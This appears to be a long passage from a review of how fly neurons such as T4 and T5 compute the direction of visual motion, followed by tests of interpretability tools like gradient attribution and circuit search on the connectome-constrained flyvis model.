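Barlow and Levick recorded from direction-selective cells in rabbits and then built a model to explain the recordings, but in insects the model came first. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published it in 1956 to explain which way beetles turned as they walked on a spherical maze. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) describes the search for cells that matched the model, which made little progress for over half a century. Anatomists had drawn most of the candidates, but the cells were too small for electrodes. Researchers first recorded their responses to motion in 2013, in fruit flies with genes that made chosen types of neuron glow when active.

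### The Hassenstein-Reichardt detector

A single photoreceptor responds in the same way whichever direction a light crosses it, so a motion detector has to compare at least two points. Call them A and B, and let A(t) and B(t) be how much brighter each is than the background at time t. If a spot takes time τ to move from A to B, the signal at B is a copy of the signal at A, but later by τ. Delaying A's signal by τ makes the two coincide, and their product A(t − τ)B(t) is then large. A mirror-image unit computes A(t)B(t − τ), which is large for motion from B to A. The detector subtracts one from the other:

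R = A(t − τ)B(t) − A(t)B(t − τ)

Suppose τ is one time step, the first point changes at step 1, and the second changes at step 2. A change is +1 if the point gets brighter and −1 if it gets darker. The table gives the values at step 2.

| Stimulus | A(t − τ)B(t) | A(t)B(t − τ) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot, A then B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright spot, B then A | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Dark spot, A then B | −1 × −1 = 1 | 0 | +1 |
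| Bright at A, then dark at B | 1 × −1 = −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, the spot moves from A to B, but because its contrast flips on the way, the detector signals motion from B to A. This is the reverse-phi illusion, which humans and macaques also experience. When the contrast of a moving pattern flips between frames, flies turn against the real motion, as *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) notes.

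The detector also makes a less obvious prediction about moving stripes. Suppose the brightness varies as a sine wave with contrast C, so that A(t) = C sin(ωt) and B(t) = C sin(ωt − φ). Here ω measures how many stripes pass each second, and φ is how far B lags behind A. In the difference between the two products, the parts that oscillate cancel, which leaves

R = C² sin(φ) sin(ωτ)

The response is therefore steady, and doubling the contrast quadruples it. It is strongest when ωτ is a quarter of a cycle, whatever the width of the stripes. Wide stripes have to move faster than narrow ones to pass at that rate, so the detector has a best frequency but no single best speed. (The original model uses a smoothing filter instead of an exact delay, so its response falls off more gradually.)

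In the 1970s, researchers found large neurons in the fly's brain that behave much like R. These tangential cells become more excited by motion in one direction and less excited by motion in the other, and Borst and colleagues report that their responses depend on frequency and contrast in close agreement with the model. But each cell collects signals from a large part of the visual field, so the local comparisons must happen earlier. *What is Missing?* (2026) uses the detector as an example of a neuron that encodes the absence of one thing as well as the presence of another. A tool that labels neurons by the inputs that activate them most would report only one of a tangential cell's two directions.

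### From the eye to T4 and T5

A fruit fly's eye has about 750 facets, each of which collects light from about 5 degrees of the visual field. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* (Currier, Pang and Clandinin, 2023) describes the layers of neurons behind the eye. Photoreceptors that face the same point send their signals to the same column of neurons, and neighbouring columns handle neighbouring points. The signals pass through a layer called the lamina to the medulla, where each column has more than 60 types of cell.

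The lamina splits the signals into an ON channel for brightening and an OFF channel for darkening. Blocking the output of one lamina cell type, L1, weakened the tangential cells' responses to brightening, while blocking another, L2, weakened their responses to darkening. The ON channel leads to T4 cells and the OFF channel to T5 cells. Each type has four subtypes, one each for upward, downward, forward and backward motion.

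A T4 cell collects input from about seven columns through its dendrite, the branched part that receives synapses. Electron microscopy has shown that different inputs contact different parts of the dendrite, in an order that follows the cell's preferred direction.

| Part of the dendrite | Inputs to T4 | Inputs to T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached first by preferred motion | Mi9: slow, inhibits, active in the dark | Tm9: slow, excites |
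| Middle | Mi1 and Tm3: fast, excite | Tm1, Tm2 and Tm4: faster, excite |
| Reached last | Mi4 and C3: delayed, inhibit | CT1: probably inhibits |

Imaging and silencing experiments identify T4 and T5 cells as the local motion detectors. In calcium recordings, T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and none of their main inputs was direction selective. When researchers blocked both types, tangential cells lost all response to motion, and flies stopped turning to follow a moving scene. Blocking only T4 removed the responses to bright edges, and blocking only T5 removed those to dark edges. As with starburst cells, silencing alone could not have shown where direction selectivity begins, but the recordings from the input cells provide evidence that it begins in T4 and T5.

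Researchers have also found the circuit that performs the detector's subtraction. T4 and T5 cells excite tangential cells that share their preferred direction. They also excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress tangential cells that prefer the opposite direction. Blocking T4 and T5 therefore removes both the positive and negative responses of the tangential cells.

The detector correctly predicts the reverse-phi illusion, but the fly seems to produce it in another way. The detector multiplies a bright signal by a dark one, while in the fly those signals travel mostly in separate ON and OFF channels. Borst and colleagues describe experiments in which a brief bright pulse at one point and a brief dark pulse at the next produced no response in tangential cells. Lasting changes in brightness did produce the reversed response, probably because they left weak, lasting signals in the input neurons.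 Other recordings suggest that the two channels do interact in T4 and T5, though not by multiplication.

### Enhancement or suppression

The original detector and Barlow and Levick's model predict different responses to two flashes in neighbouring places. The original detector multiplies its inputs, so the response to the preferred order should be larger than the sum of the responses to each flash alone (preferred-direction enhancement). Barlow and Levick's model uses inhibition, which should make the response to the null order smaller than the sum (null-direction suppression), as they found in rabbits.

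Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, tested this by shining light through a telescope onto single columns of the fly's eye while recording calcium in T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They found only enhancement between the two lowest columns, which upward motion reaches first, only suppression between the two highest, and both effects in the middle. This fits the wiring, since Mi9 contacts the end of the dendrite that preferred motion reaches first and Mi4 contacts the other end. Leong, Esch and colleagues, in *Direction Selectivity in Drosophila Emerges from Preferred-Direction Enhancement and Null-Direction Suppression*, independently reached a similar conclusion. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, then found both effects in all four subtypes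 of T4 and T5.

The size of the flashes affected the result. When Haag and colleagues used bars 180 degrees long, T4 cells hardly responded to single flashes, so there was almost nothing to suppress and only enhancement was visible. With bars 4.5 degrees long, the same test showed both enhancement and suppression. The reviewers of *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* also pointed out that the study had no direct measurements from dendrites, and that a response smaller than the sum does not prove that inhibition caused it.

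Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2018), in *Simple integration of fast excitation and offset, delayed inhibition computes directional selectivity*, recorded voltage from T4 cells and explained their selectivity differently, by fast excitation and slower inhibition from a neighbouring location. In *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019) recorded voltage from 17 T5 cells. They flashed pairs of dark bars of two widths, at two speeds and in many positions, and never found enhancement. Null-direction suppression was common, and responses were more direction selective when it was stronger. The wider bars covered nearly the whole receptive field, so small stimuli can't easily explain the lack of enhancement.

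They also fitted a model with one excitatory and one inhibitory input to each T5 cell, using only the cell's responses to stationary flashes. The model then predicted the cell's responses to moving bars and gratings, which were not used in the fitting. This is good evidence that excitation and inhibition are enough to explain T5's voltage, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in the cell.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between calcium and voltage. Calcium channels can amplify small differences in voltage, as in the simulations of starburst cells. Suppose, for simplicity, that the calcium signal is the square of the voltage. Suppose also that each flash alone raises the voltage by 1, and that the two flashes together, in the preferred order, raise it by 1.8.

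| Measurement | Each flash alone | Expected sum | Both flashes | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | Slight suppression |
| Calcium | 1 | 2 | 3.24 | Enhancement |

The same cell would therefore support either side, depending on what the experimenter measured. Haag and colleagues recorded calcium at the ends of the cells' output fibres, whereas Gruntman and colleagues recorded voltage at the cell body. Calcium more closely reflects what the cell transmits, while voltage more closely reflects how it combines its inputs.

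Wienecke, Leong and Clandinin (2018), in *Linear Summation Underlies Direction Selectivity in Drosophila*, measured voltage and calcium in T5 cells and found amplification only in the calcium. They concluded that the voltage is the sum of the inputs. A sum can look direction selective if the inputs have different delays. Suppose two inputs each add 1 to the voltage for one step, and one of them is delayed by a step. In the preferred direction they coincide and the voltage reaches 2 for one step, while in the null direction it reaches 1 at two separate times. The total over time is 2 in both directions, but a threshold at 1.5 would pass only the preferred direction.

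Gruntman and colleagues object that the voltages they recorded were consistently smaller than the sum. But they judged direction selectivity by peak voltage, and a reviewer of *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* warned that the result can depend on the choice of measure. Experimenters can count spikes in cells that fire them, but T4 and T5 seem to use graded voltages, so it is less clear what to measure.

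### How a T4 cell approximates multiplication

Mi9 is an odd input for T4, a detector of bright edges, because it inhibits T4 and is active in the dark. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (Borst, 2018) showed how Mi9 could produce this enhancement. Its inhibition opens channels in T4's membrane, and current leaks through them. When light silences Mi9, some of these channels close, and the same excitatory current then produces a larger change in T4's voltage.

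Borst's equation makes this precise. If x is the strength of the excitatory input and m the strength of inhibition from Mi9, both relative to the membrane's normal leak, then the voltage in millivolts is

V = (50x − 10m) / (x + m + 1)

In the dark, x = 0 and m = 1, so V = −5. The rises from this level are:

- **Mi9 silenced by light, no excitation (x = 0, m = 0):** V = 0, a rise of 5.
- **Excitation, Mi9 still active (x = 1, m = 1):** V = 13.3, a rise of 18.3.
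- **Excitation with Mi9 silenced (x = 1, m = 0):** V = 25, a rise of 30.

The combined rise of 30 is larger than the sum of the separate rises, 23.3. Two excitatory inputs could not do this in such a simple membrane, where each alone would raise the voltage by 25 but both together would raise it by only 33.3. The operation is not exact multiplication, because then neither input would have any effect alone.

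Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, found strong evidence for this mechanism in living flies. Mi9 releases glutamate, and when they applied glutamate to T4 dendrites, the cells' resistance (how far the voltage moves for a given current) fell by about 25%. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, resistance rose to about 147% of its initial value just before the voltage rose. Motion in the null direction and dark edges produced no such peak.

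They then reduced the amount of the channel through which glutamate inhibits T4. The cells' resistance in the dark rose to roughly the peak level of normal cells, and the peak during preferred motion disappeared. The cells also became less selective for direction. An edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction produced 73% of the response to preferred motion in normal cells and 90% in the altered cells.

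When researchers made the same change in both T4 and T5, flies turned too strongly in response to bright edges but normally in response to dark ones. T5 has this channel only at its output end, so the problem probably began in the dendrites of T4. Normal flies tend to keep a dark bar in front of them, but the altered flies did so no better than chance.

Groschner and colleagues could not see Mi9's contribution clearly when they mapped T4's receptive field from its responses to random patterns, but they found it by measuring T4's electrical resistance. A tool that detects only inputs that raise or lower a cell's activity could miss one like Mi9, which mainly changes how strongly the cell responds to its other inputs.

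A researcher could find Mi9 by ablation but might arrive at either description of what it does. In Borst's equation, a researcher can ablate Mi9 by setting m to 0 or to its value in the dark. The table gives the rise in voltage from the resting level in each case.

| Condition | Excitation without light on Mi9's column | Preferred motion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.3 | 30 |
| Mi9 set to 0 | 25 | 25 |
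| Mi9 fixed at its level in the dark | 18.3 | 18.3 |

Both ablations remove the difference between the responses to the two stimuli. Setting Mi9 to 0 raises the response to the wrong stimulus, which suggests that Mi9 normally suppresses it. Fixing Mi9 at its dark level lowers the response to preferred motion, which suggests that Mi9 normally enhances it. The real experiment resembles the first ablation, so Groschner and colleagues describe the channel as weakening responses to other directions, even though the underlying operation amplifies excitation. Whether Mi9 is described as enhancing or suppressing responses therefore depends partly on the baseline.

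Their own model reproduced T4's voltage well, but they fitted a threshold and strength for each input and left out about 15% of the cell's inputs. A newer paper, *Homotypic dendritic interactions constrain growth and receptor distribution in Drosophila T4 neurons* (2026), reports that T4 cells still functioned after researchers killed their neighbours of the same subtype, which suggests that T4 doesn't need help from those neighbours.

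### What is still missing from T5

T5 responds to dark edges much as T4 responds to bright ones, but its wiring is different. It has no input like Mi9, and the inputs that come from single columns all release acetylcholine, which normally excites. Gruntman and colleagues considered whether T5 might work without inhibition if light or darkness reduced one of its excitatory inputs. Such a model could reproduce the responses to the flashes used to fit it, but it responded too strongly to motion in the null direction. They concluded that T5 very probably receives local inhibition. The most likely source was CT1, one enormous cell whose parts may work as separate local neurons.

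T5's voltage falls when its receptive field gets brighter, although researchers had thought that all its main inputs responded only to darkening. In *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Silies (2021) used calcium recordings to show that three of these inputs, Tm9, Tm2 and CT1, also carry information about brightening. In Tm9, for example, calcium falls in response to bright bars. A simulated T5 without such signals was still direction selective, but its voltage did not fall during the bright parts of a moving grating, so checking only its preferred direction would not have revealed that the signals were missing.

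In *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (2026), Henning, Ketkar and colleagues silenced C2 and C3, inhibitory cells that send signals back to earlier stages of the pathway. Silencing both made T4 and T5 less direction selective, mainly by increasing their responses to motion in the null direction. C3 makes only a few synapses on T4. C2 makes none on T4 or T5, but it inhibits Mi1, whose responses were larger and slower when C2 was silenced.

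This helps to explain why drugs that block the transmitter GABA throughout the brain abolish direction selectivity in T4 and T5, while removing the main GABA receptor from T5 alone barely reduces it. Some of the important inhibition seems to act on earlier cells. Henning and colleagues suggest that this indirect inhibition may work alongside direct inhibition of T4 and T5, giving the circuit two ways to perform the same function. If so, a list of the cells that contact T4 and T5 leaves out part of the mechanism.

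Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, propose a source of enhancement inside T5. The cell's output fibre contains sodium channels of a kind that usually produces spikes. When the researchers put these channels into cultured cells, a small current kept flowing between about −60 and −30 millivolts. In a detailed simulation of T5, this current amplified inputs that arrived together and sharpened the cell's directional tuning. Changing the channels to nearly eliminate this current removed most of the amplification. A map of synapses could not have revealed this mechanism, which depends on the type and position of channels within one cell.

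The proposal is not yet fully consistent with the voltage recordings. In the simulation, the amplification was about as visible at the cell body as at the end of the output fibre, but Gruntman and colleagues recorded from T5 cell bodies and saw none. One possible reason is that they injected a small current to hold the cells at −60 to −55 millivolts, near the bottom of the range in which the sodium current flows. Vieira and colleagues accept that direct evidence will require changing the channels in living flies.

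### Different operations with the same tuning

One can easily build several detectors that give the same result on the usual test, identifying which way a spot is moving. The three below all respond most strongly to motion from A to B. The first multiplies its inputs, the second uses inhibition as in Barlow and Levick's model, and the third adds its inputs and applies a threshold. The table gives the peak response of each.

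| Stimulus | A(t − 1) × B(t) | max(0, A(t) − B(t − 1)) | max(0, A(t − 1) + B(t) − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B then A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flash at A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A then B, half as bright | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The inhibitory, multiplying and adding-with-threshold detectors all have a perfect direction selectivity index. A flash at A alone distinguishes the inhibitory detector from the other two. Ablating B does too, because the inhibitory detector then responds to motion in both directions and the others respond to neither. Only a change in brightness distinguishes multiplication from addition with a threshold, so a tool might correctly predict every response to full-brightness motion and still identify the wrong operation.

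Measurements further along the pathway can also hide the difference. Haag and colleagues simulated detectors with enhancement alone, suppression alone, or both. The detectors with only one mechanism responded strongly to null motion, while the detector with both hardly responded to it. But after the model subtracted detectors with opposite preferences, as the fly's tangential cells in effect do, all three versions responded similarly. This helps explain how the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector could fit behaviour and tangential cell responses so well for decades while the mechanism in T4 and T5 remained unsettled.

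Models built from the connectome have the same weakness when used as evidence. *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses* (2025) presents a model in which T4 and T5 have the right preferred directions, and takes this as a sign that the model captures their direction selectivity accurately. The model may reproduce that function without computing it the way the fly does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) attributes T4's selectivity in its model mainly to the timing of inhibition from Mi4, which is closer to Gruntman and colleagues' account than to the one based on release from Mi9's inhibition.

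Researchers can test tools on a downloadable simulation of a T4 cell, *Drosophila T4 neuron (Gruntman et al 2018)*, published by Gruntman and Romani (2018). It combines fast excitation with slow inhibition from a neighbouring location, so a tool that reported those two inputs would be right about the simulation. Researchers dispute whether it would also be right about the fly. A benchmark for the real circuit should include single flashes, several levels of brightness and the effects of silencing particular cells. It should also state whether each response is a voltage or a calcium signal.

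### A reference answer for the fly

T4 and T5 need separate explanations because their similar responses seem to come from different mechanisms. Their four preferred directions are also approximate. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) links the variation in these directions across the visual field to the arrangement of the eye's facets.

| Kind of knowledge | Reference answer | Status |
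|---|---|---|
| Function | T4 signals the direction of moving bright edges and T5 that of moving dark edges, each with four subtypes | Settled |
| Wiring | Different inputs contact T4 and T5 in an order that follows the preferred direction; tangential cells receive excitation for one direction and inhibition for the other | Main connections settled; the source of T5's inhibition and the role of feedback are not |
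| Algorithm | Each cell compares neighbouring points after different delays, and responds weakly to null motion | Comparison settled; disputed how far the voltage is a simple sum, and where enhancement arises in T5 |
| Physical mechanism | In T4, light silences Mi9, which raises the cell's resistance and amplifies excitation; in T5, a lasting sodium current may amplify it | Strong evidence for T4; only simulations for T5 |

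## Interpretability tools scored in a model of fly vision

Several entries in the fly's reference answer are still disputed. Researchers can't settle them by removing each kind of connection in turn from a living fly, but they can do this in a computer model of the circuit. The best-developed model is flyvis, which Janne Lappalainen and colleagues introduced in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Flyvis is an artificial neural network whose cells and connections correspond to real ones in the fly, so researchers can run tools made for AI models on it and check the results by experimenting on the model.

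### How flyvis works

flyvis contains 64 cell types, from the photoreceptors to T4 and T5, arranged in 721 columns. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Lappalainen and colleagues combined several partial electron-microscope maps into one typical wiring pattern and repeated it across the visual field, so all T4 cells of the same subtype have the same inputs, except near the edges.

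The voltage V of each neuron follows a simple equation:

τ dV/dt = −V + R + e + Σ wⱼ max(0, Vⱼ)

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, R is its resting voltage, and e is the light it receives, which is zero for everything except photoreceptors. The sum runs over the neurons that connect to it. Each weight is

w = ± α N

where N is the number of synapses in the connectome and α is the strength of a single synapse. The sign depends on whether the connection excites or inhibits, which the researchers inferred mainly from the transmitter that each cell type produces.

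Training adjusts only α, τ and R and keeps the synapse counts and signs fixed. Each of the 604 classes of connection from one cell type to another has a single α. There are also 65 values each of τ and R (CT1 counts twice because its parts in two regions act separately), for a total of 734 free parameters. A network of this size with no wiring data and no shared parameters would have about 2.2 billion.

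Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image, using clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small second network, the decoder, turns the activity of 34 cell types into the estimate. The decoder receives only the activity at the current moment, so the simulated cells have to detect the motion. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network, which have the same wiring but ended up with different parameters.

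The models are not very good at estimating motion. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) reports errors from 5.13 to 5.74 for the 50 models, compared with an average error of 5.77 for an estimate of no motion anywhere. The more interesting result is that the simulated cells closely resemble real ones, even though training used no recordings from flies.

### What the wiring contributes and what training adds

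Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types prefer brightening (ON) or darkening (OFF). The median response across the 50 models had the right preference for all 32, and the model with the lowest error was right about 30. The ensemble also correctly predicted that T4 is selective for moving bright edges and T5 for moving dark ones, and that their main inputs are not direction selective. Some predictions were wrong. For example, the best-performing group of models predicted that light excites Tm4, but in the fly light inhibits it.

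To find out where this success came from, Lappalainen and colleagues removed parts of the recipe and built new sets of models.

| What the models had | ON or OFF preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained parameters | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, signs, and which cells connect, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
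| Training, and only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The score of 32 out of 32 is less impressive given the second row, which shows that an untrained network also does well. The signs of the connections largely determine the answer. If light excites one cell, which inhibits a second, which inhibits a third, then light excites the third at almost any connection strength. Direction selectivity also depends on delays and relative strengths, which the connectome doesn't provide, so the results for T4 and T5 are better evidence that training found something.

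Niimi (2026), in *The (Butter)fly Dream*, compared trained and untrained networks more directly. The untrained ones had the fly's synapse counts and signs, with everything else at its starting value. Niimi showed both short film clips, some with neighbouring frames swapped, and trained a simple classifier to pick out the altered clips from the cells' responses. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one swapped pair of frames, the classifier scored 0.73 on the trained networks and 0.54 on the untrained ones. With seven swapped pairs, it scored 0.97 and 0.63. The wiring alone therefore makes little information available about the order of events, which a motion detector needs. But the classifier detected nearly frozen clips about as well from the untrained networks' responses (0.95 against 0.96), so those responses are not simply noise.

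An untrained network like Niimi's would be a useful control for interpretability tools, much like the scrambled networks described earlier. If a tool returned the same "motion circuit" before and after training, that circuit would reflect only the connectome and nothing the network had learned.

The choice of starting parameters can create a difference in error between networks with real and shuffled wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, first started both networks from parameters already trained on the real wiring. After five more training steps, the network with the real wiring had a lower error, 0.514 against 0.698. When both networks started from the same random parameters, this advantage disappeared. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, so the result is weak evidence about fully trained networks.

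Liu found an even clearer case by rotating all the connections by 180 degrees. With the same parameters, the rotated network performs the same computation on a rotated image, and Liu calculated that its error could come within about 0.07 of the original's. With the original parameters and decoder, however, its error was 7.01, worse than reporting no motion at all. Shuffling synapse counts between positions, which does damage the motion detectors, gave an error of 5.74. The rotated network did worse than the shuffled ones in all 50 models, likely because its cells still detect motion but the decoder reports the opposite direction. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still did worse. Lappalainen and colleagues avoided this problem by training each reduced version separately.

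They also tested their general approach on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, where they could compare the results with the original network's activity. Using only the information about which neurons were connected, they trained copies on the same task. When each network had only 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38 because many more solutions were possible. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. The fly's circuit is sparse, and synapse counts give relative strengths within each connection class, so flyvis should fall somewhere between these cases.

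### Attribution scored against every connection

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, used flyvis to test gradient attribution. The test used the ten models with the lowest recorded task errors. These decode the direction of simple moving stripes correctly at every contrast tested, even though their estimates for the film are poor. Dhawan intervened on each of the 604 connection classes in turn and measured

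effect = (M − M after the intervention) / M

where M is how strongly the decoder reports motion in the stripes' true direction. A second set of measurements used stripes that swap light and dark at each step, which the models report as moving backwards.

This gives a reference answer without a planted circuit, since the effects come from experiments on a network that nobody designed by hand. It also avoids the faithfulness scores used for language models. However, the effect of a connection depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. Suppose the decoder's answer is simply the sum of the currents from two connections:

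| Connection | Current during the test clip | Average current during other clips | Effect of setting it to zero | Effect of setting it to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Setting a connection to zero measures how much the answer depends on having the connection at all, and A matters most by that measure. B matters most when each connection is set to its average instead, which measures how much the answer depends on what the connection carries about this particular clip. Neither ranking is wrong, so a claim that a connection is "important" is incomplete unless it states the replacement value.

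Dhawan used three main replacements: zero, the average current during clips of stripes moving in other directions, and the current recorded while the model processed the other kind of stripes. The simplest attribution method tested was edge attribution patching, which applies the usual estimate, gradient times change, to each connection's current. Every gradient in the example is 1, so with zero as the replacement, the method gives A and B scores of 10 and 2. These scores are exactly right for the first question but in the wrong order for the second. Subtracting the average current first gives scores of 1 and 2.

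The other method was integrated gradients. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the measured effects, averaged over the ten models and both kinds of stripes. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Replacement assumed by the method | Replacement used in the experiment | Edge attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.70 |
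| Zero | Average of other clips | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Average of other clips | Average of other clips | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Zero | Current from the other stripes | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Current from the other stripes | Current from the other stripes | 0.79 | 0.38 |

For the average of other clips, which Dhawan treats as the main test, matching the method to the experiment raised the correlation of edge attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872. The improvement was nearly as large among the 100 most important connections, from 0.132 to 0.783, so noise in the order of the hundreds of connections with almost no effect does not by itself explain the low figure.

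The mismatch had little effect on AUROC, a more forgiving measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the 20 with the largest measured effects ranks above a randomly chosen one from the other 584. It stayed above 0.91 for every combination of method and replacement, and matching raised it only from 0.933 to 0.970 for edge attribution patching. The difference still matters to someone reading the list from the top, because about 39 unimportant connections outrank an average important one at 0.933, compared with about 18 at 0.970. The matched method placed about 13 of the 20 most important connections in its own top 20, and the mismatched method placed just under 10.

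So a researcher can probably use either version to shortlist connections to test by hand. But to say that one connection matters twice as much as another, they need an attribution that matches the intended intervention.

Integrated gradients did worse than the simple method here, although it did better on the planted circuits of Gupta and colleagues. One plausible reason is that Dhawan's version changes all 604 connection strengths together, whereas the experiments changed one at a time. Halfway through, every connection is at half strength, and the gradients at that point may have little to do with the effect of removing a single connection from the intact network.

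Dhawan had expected attribution to overlook inhibitory connections in particular. The retina example gave a reason to expect this, because strong inhibition can silence a cell and leave the gradient at zero. There was little sign of this in flyvis, where inhibitory connections made up 44% of the important connections that integrated gradients missed and 50% of those that edge attribution patching missed, compared with 43 to 46% of all the important connections. The gradient is zero only while a cell is completely silent, and perhaps few connections in flyvis keep their targets silent for a whole clip.

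### False circuits from a leaked stimulus

A ranking of single connections does not show which of them work together, so Dhawan looked for a sufficient circuit. He kept a chosen set of connections, ablated the rest, and ran the model on eight clips of moving stripes. A clip was correct if the decoded direction was within 45 degrees of the full model's, the strength was between half and twice the full model's, and activity stayed within bounds. A set passed if at least six of the eight clips were correct.

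When Dhawan set the other connections to zero, a greedy search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. The search adds whichever connection helps most at each step. Adding connections in order of their measured effects took a median of 320 connections to pass, more than half the network. This ranking was correct by definition, so attribution errors didn't cause the failure. The result shows how much a connection's importance can depend on which others are present.

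The search seemed to succeed when the ablated connections kept their average current from the same clip. Sixteen of 20 searches found a passing set, with a median size of only 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets gave the right answer even though they contained no path that could carry visual signals from any photoreceptor to the decoder.

The replacement currents had still indicated the direction of motion. Suppose the cells that detect leftward motion send the decoder an average current of 5 during a leftward clip and 1 during a rightward clip. If an experimenter tries to ablate this connection by replacing its current with the average from the clip being tested, the decoder receives a constant 5 for leftward motion and a constant 1 for rightward, so the direction is still identifiable. Averages from other clips avoid this problem because they stay the same for every test clip.

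A researcher could make the same mistake in a language model by replacing a component's activity with its average over the words of the prompt being tested. Checking for a path from input to output takes little work and would have exposed most of the false circuits here.

Another test had a similar problem because its pass mark had no upper limit. A set of connections passed if it produced more than 80% of the full model's output on one clip. The search found sets of two to eight connections, but they got at most two of the eight clips right. Removing most of a network can amplify what remains, and some sets passed with an output over a thousand times the original.

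### Fifty models, different circuits

Tools can also give conflicting results because the trained models work differently from one another. Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups among the 50 models when they examined T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion in the fly. T4c preferred upward motion in one group (average task error 5.297), downward motion in another (5.316), and neither in the third (5.357). In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, two of the inhibitory inputs had also swapped roles, so that Mi4 responded to darkening and Mi9 to brightening. These models detected motion in a different way with the same wiring, and their average error was less than half a percent higher than that of the upward-preferring group.

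Across the whole ensemble, models with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. This suggested that researchers could use task error to choose the most fly-like models. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) tested the idea in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* by retraining sets of models under nominally identical conditions. Task performance stayed similar, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the tuning measured in flies, and small changes in error could reorder the groups. This doesn't contradict the overall correlation, because a loose trend across 50 models is little help in choosing between groups with nearly equal errors.

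Even the model with the lowest error can have unrealistic cells. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* built a hybrid from that model by replacing its 12 parameters for T4d with those of the second-best model, whose T4d cells prefer brightening, as real ones do.

Blocking T4 and T5 in a living fly abolishes its responses to motion. When Dhawan silenced their output in the 50 flyvis models, the effect varied. Forty models got at most two of the eight clips right, eight got three or four, and two got six. Part of the loss may be unrelated to motion detection, because the silencing also removed 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs.

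Dhawan measured the responses of T4 and T5 directly to take the decoder out of the test. A subtype passed if it kept at least half of its original direction selectivity and its preferred direction moved by no more than 45 degrees. A circuit passed if at least six of the eight subtypes did. Dhawan first tested the textbook motion pathway, which comprises 32 cell types: photoreceptors, lamina cells, T4 and T5, and their well-known inputs. On its own, this circuit passed in only 4 of 50 models. Dhawan had predicted that it would pass in at least seven of the ten best models, but it passed in one of them.

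The textbook pathway is still far better than chance. Of 1,000 random sets of the same size that also included the photoreceptors, lamina cells, T4 and T5, 989 preserved none of the eight subtypes. Biologists also don't claim that the pathway would work with half of the surrounding cell types silenced. Those cells may supply steady background input that keeps the others in their working range, and every flyvis model learned its parameters with all of them present.

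A greedy search that added cell types to a core of photoreceptors, lamina cells, T4 and T5 found a passing circuit in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of seven additions. Mi1, a main input to T4, appeared in all 25. TmY15, which is not in the textbook pathway, appeared in 23, more often than Mi4 or Mi9. The count of 25 is probably too high, because the criterion sets no limit on how strongly the cells respond. When Dhawan rechecked six of the circuits with the extra requirement that the difference between preferred and null responses stay between half and twice its original size, only two passed.

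The search's success had no detectable link with a model's task error. Dhawan connects this variation with the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks, and with theoretical work by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, who found that a network's wiring alone often doesn't determine its activity. A circuit found in one trained flyvis model may not hold for the other 49.

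### Recovering the model from its activity

A different kind of tool did very well on flyvis. In *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld simulated 13,741 neurons from the centre of the model and trained a second network to predict how their voltages would change. This network received the recordings, the visual input and a list of which neurons connect, but not the connection strengths or cell types. It recovered the strengths, explaining 99% of their variation, and sorted the neurons into types with 91% accuracy. It also correctly predicted the effect of removing half of the connections.

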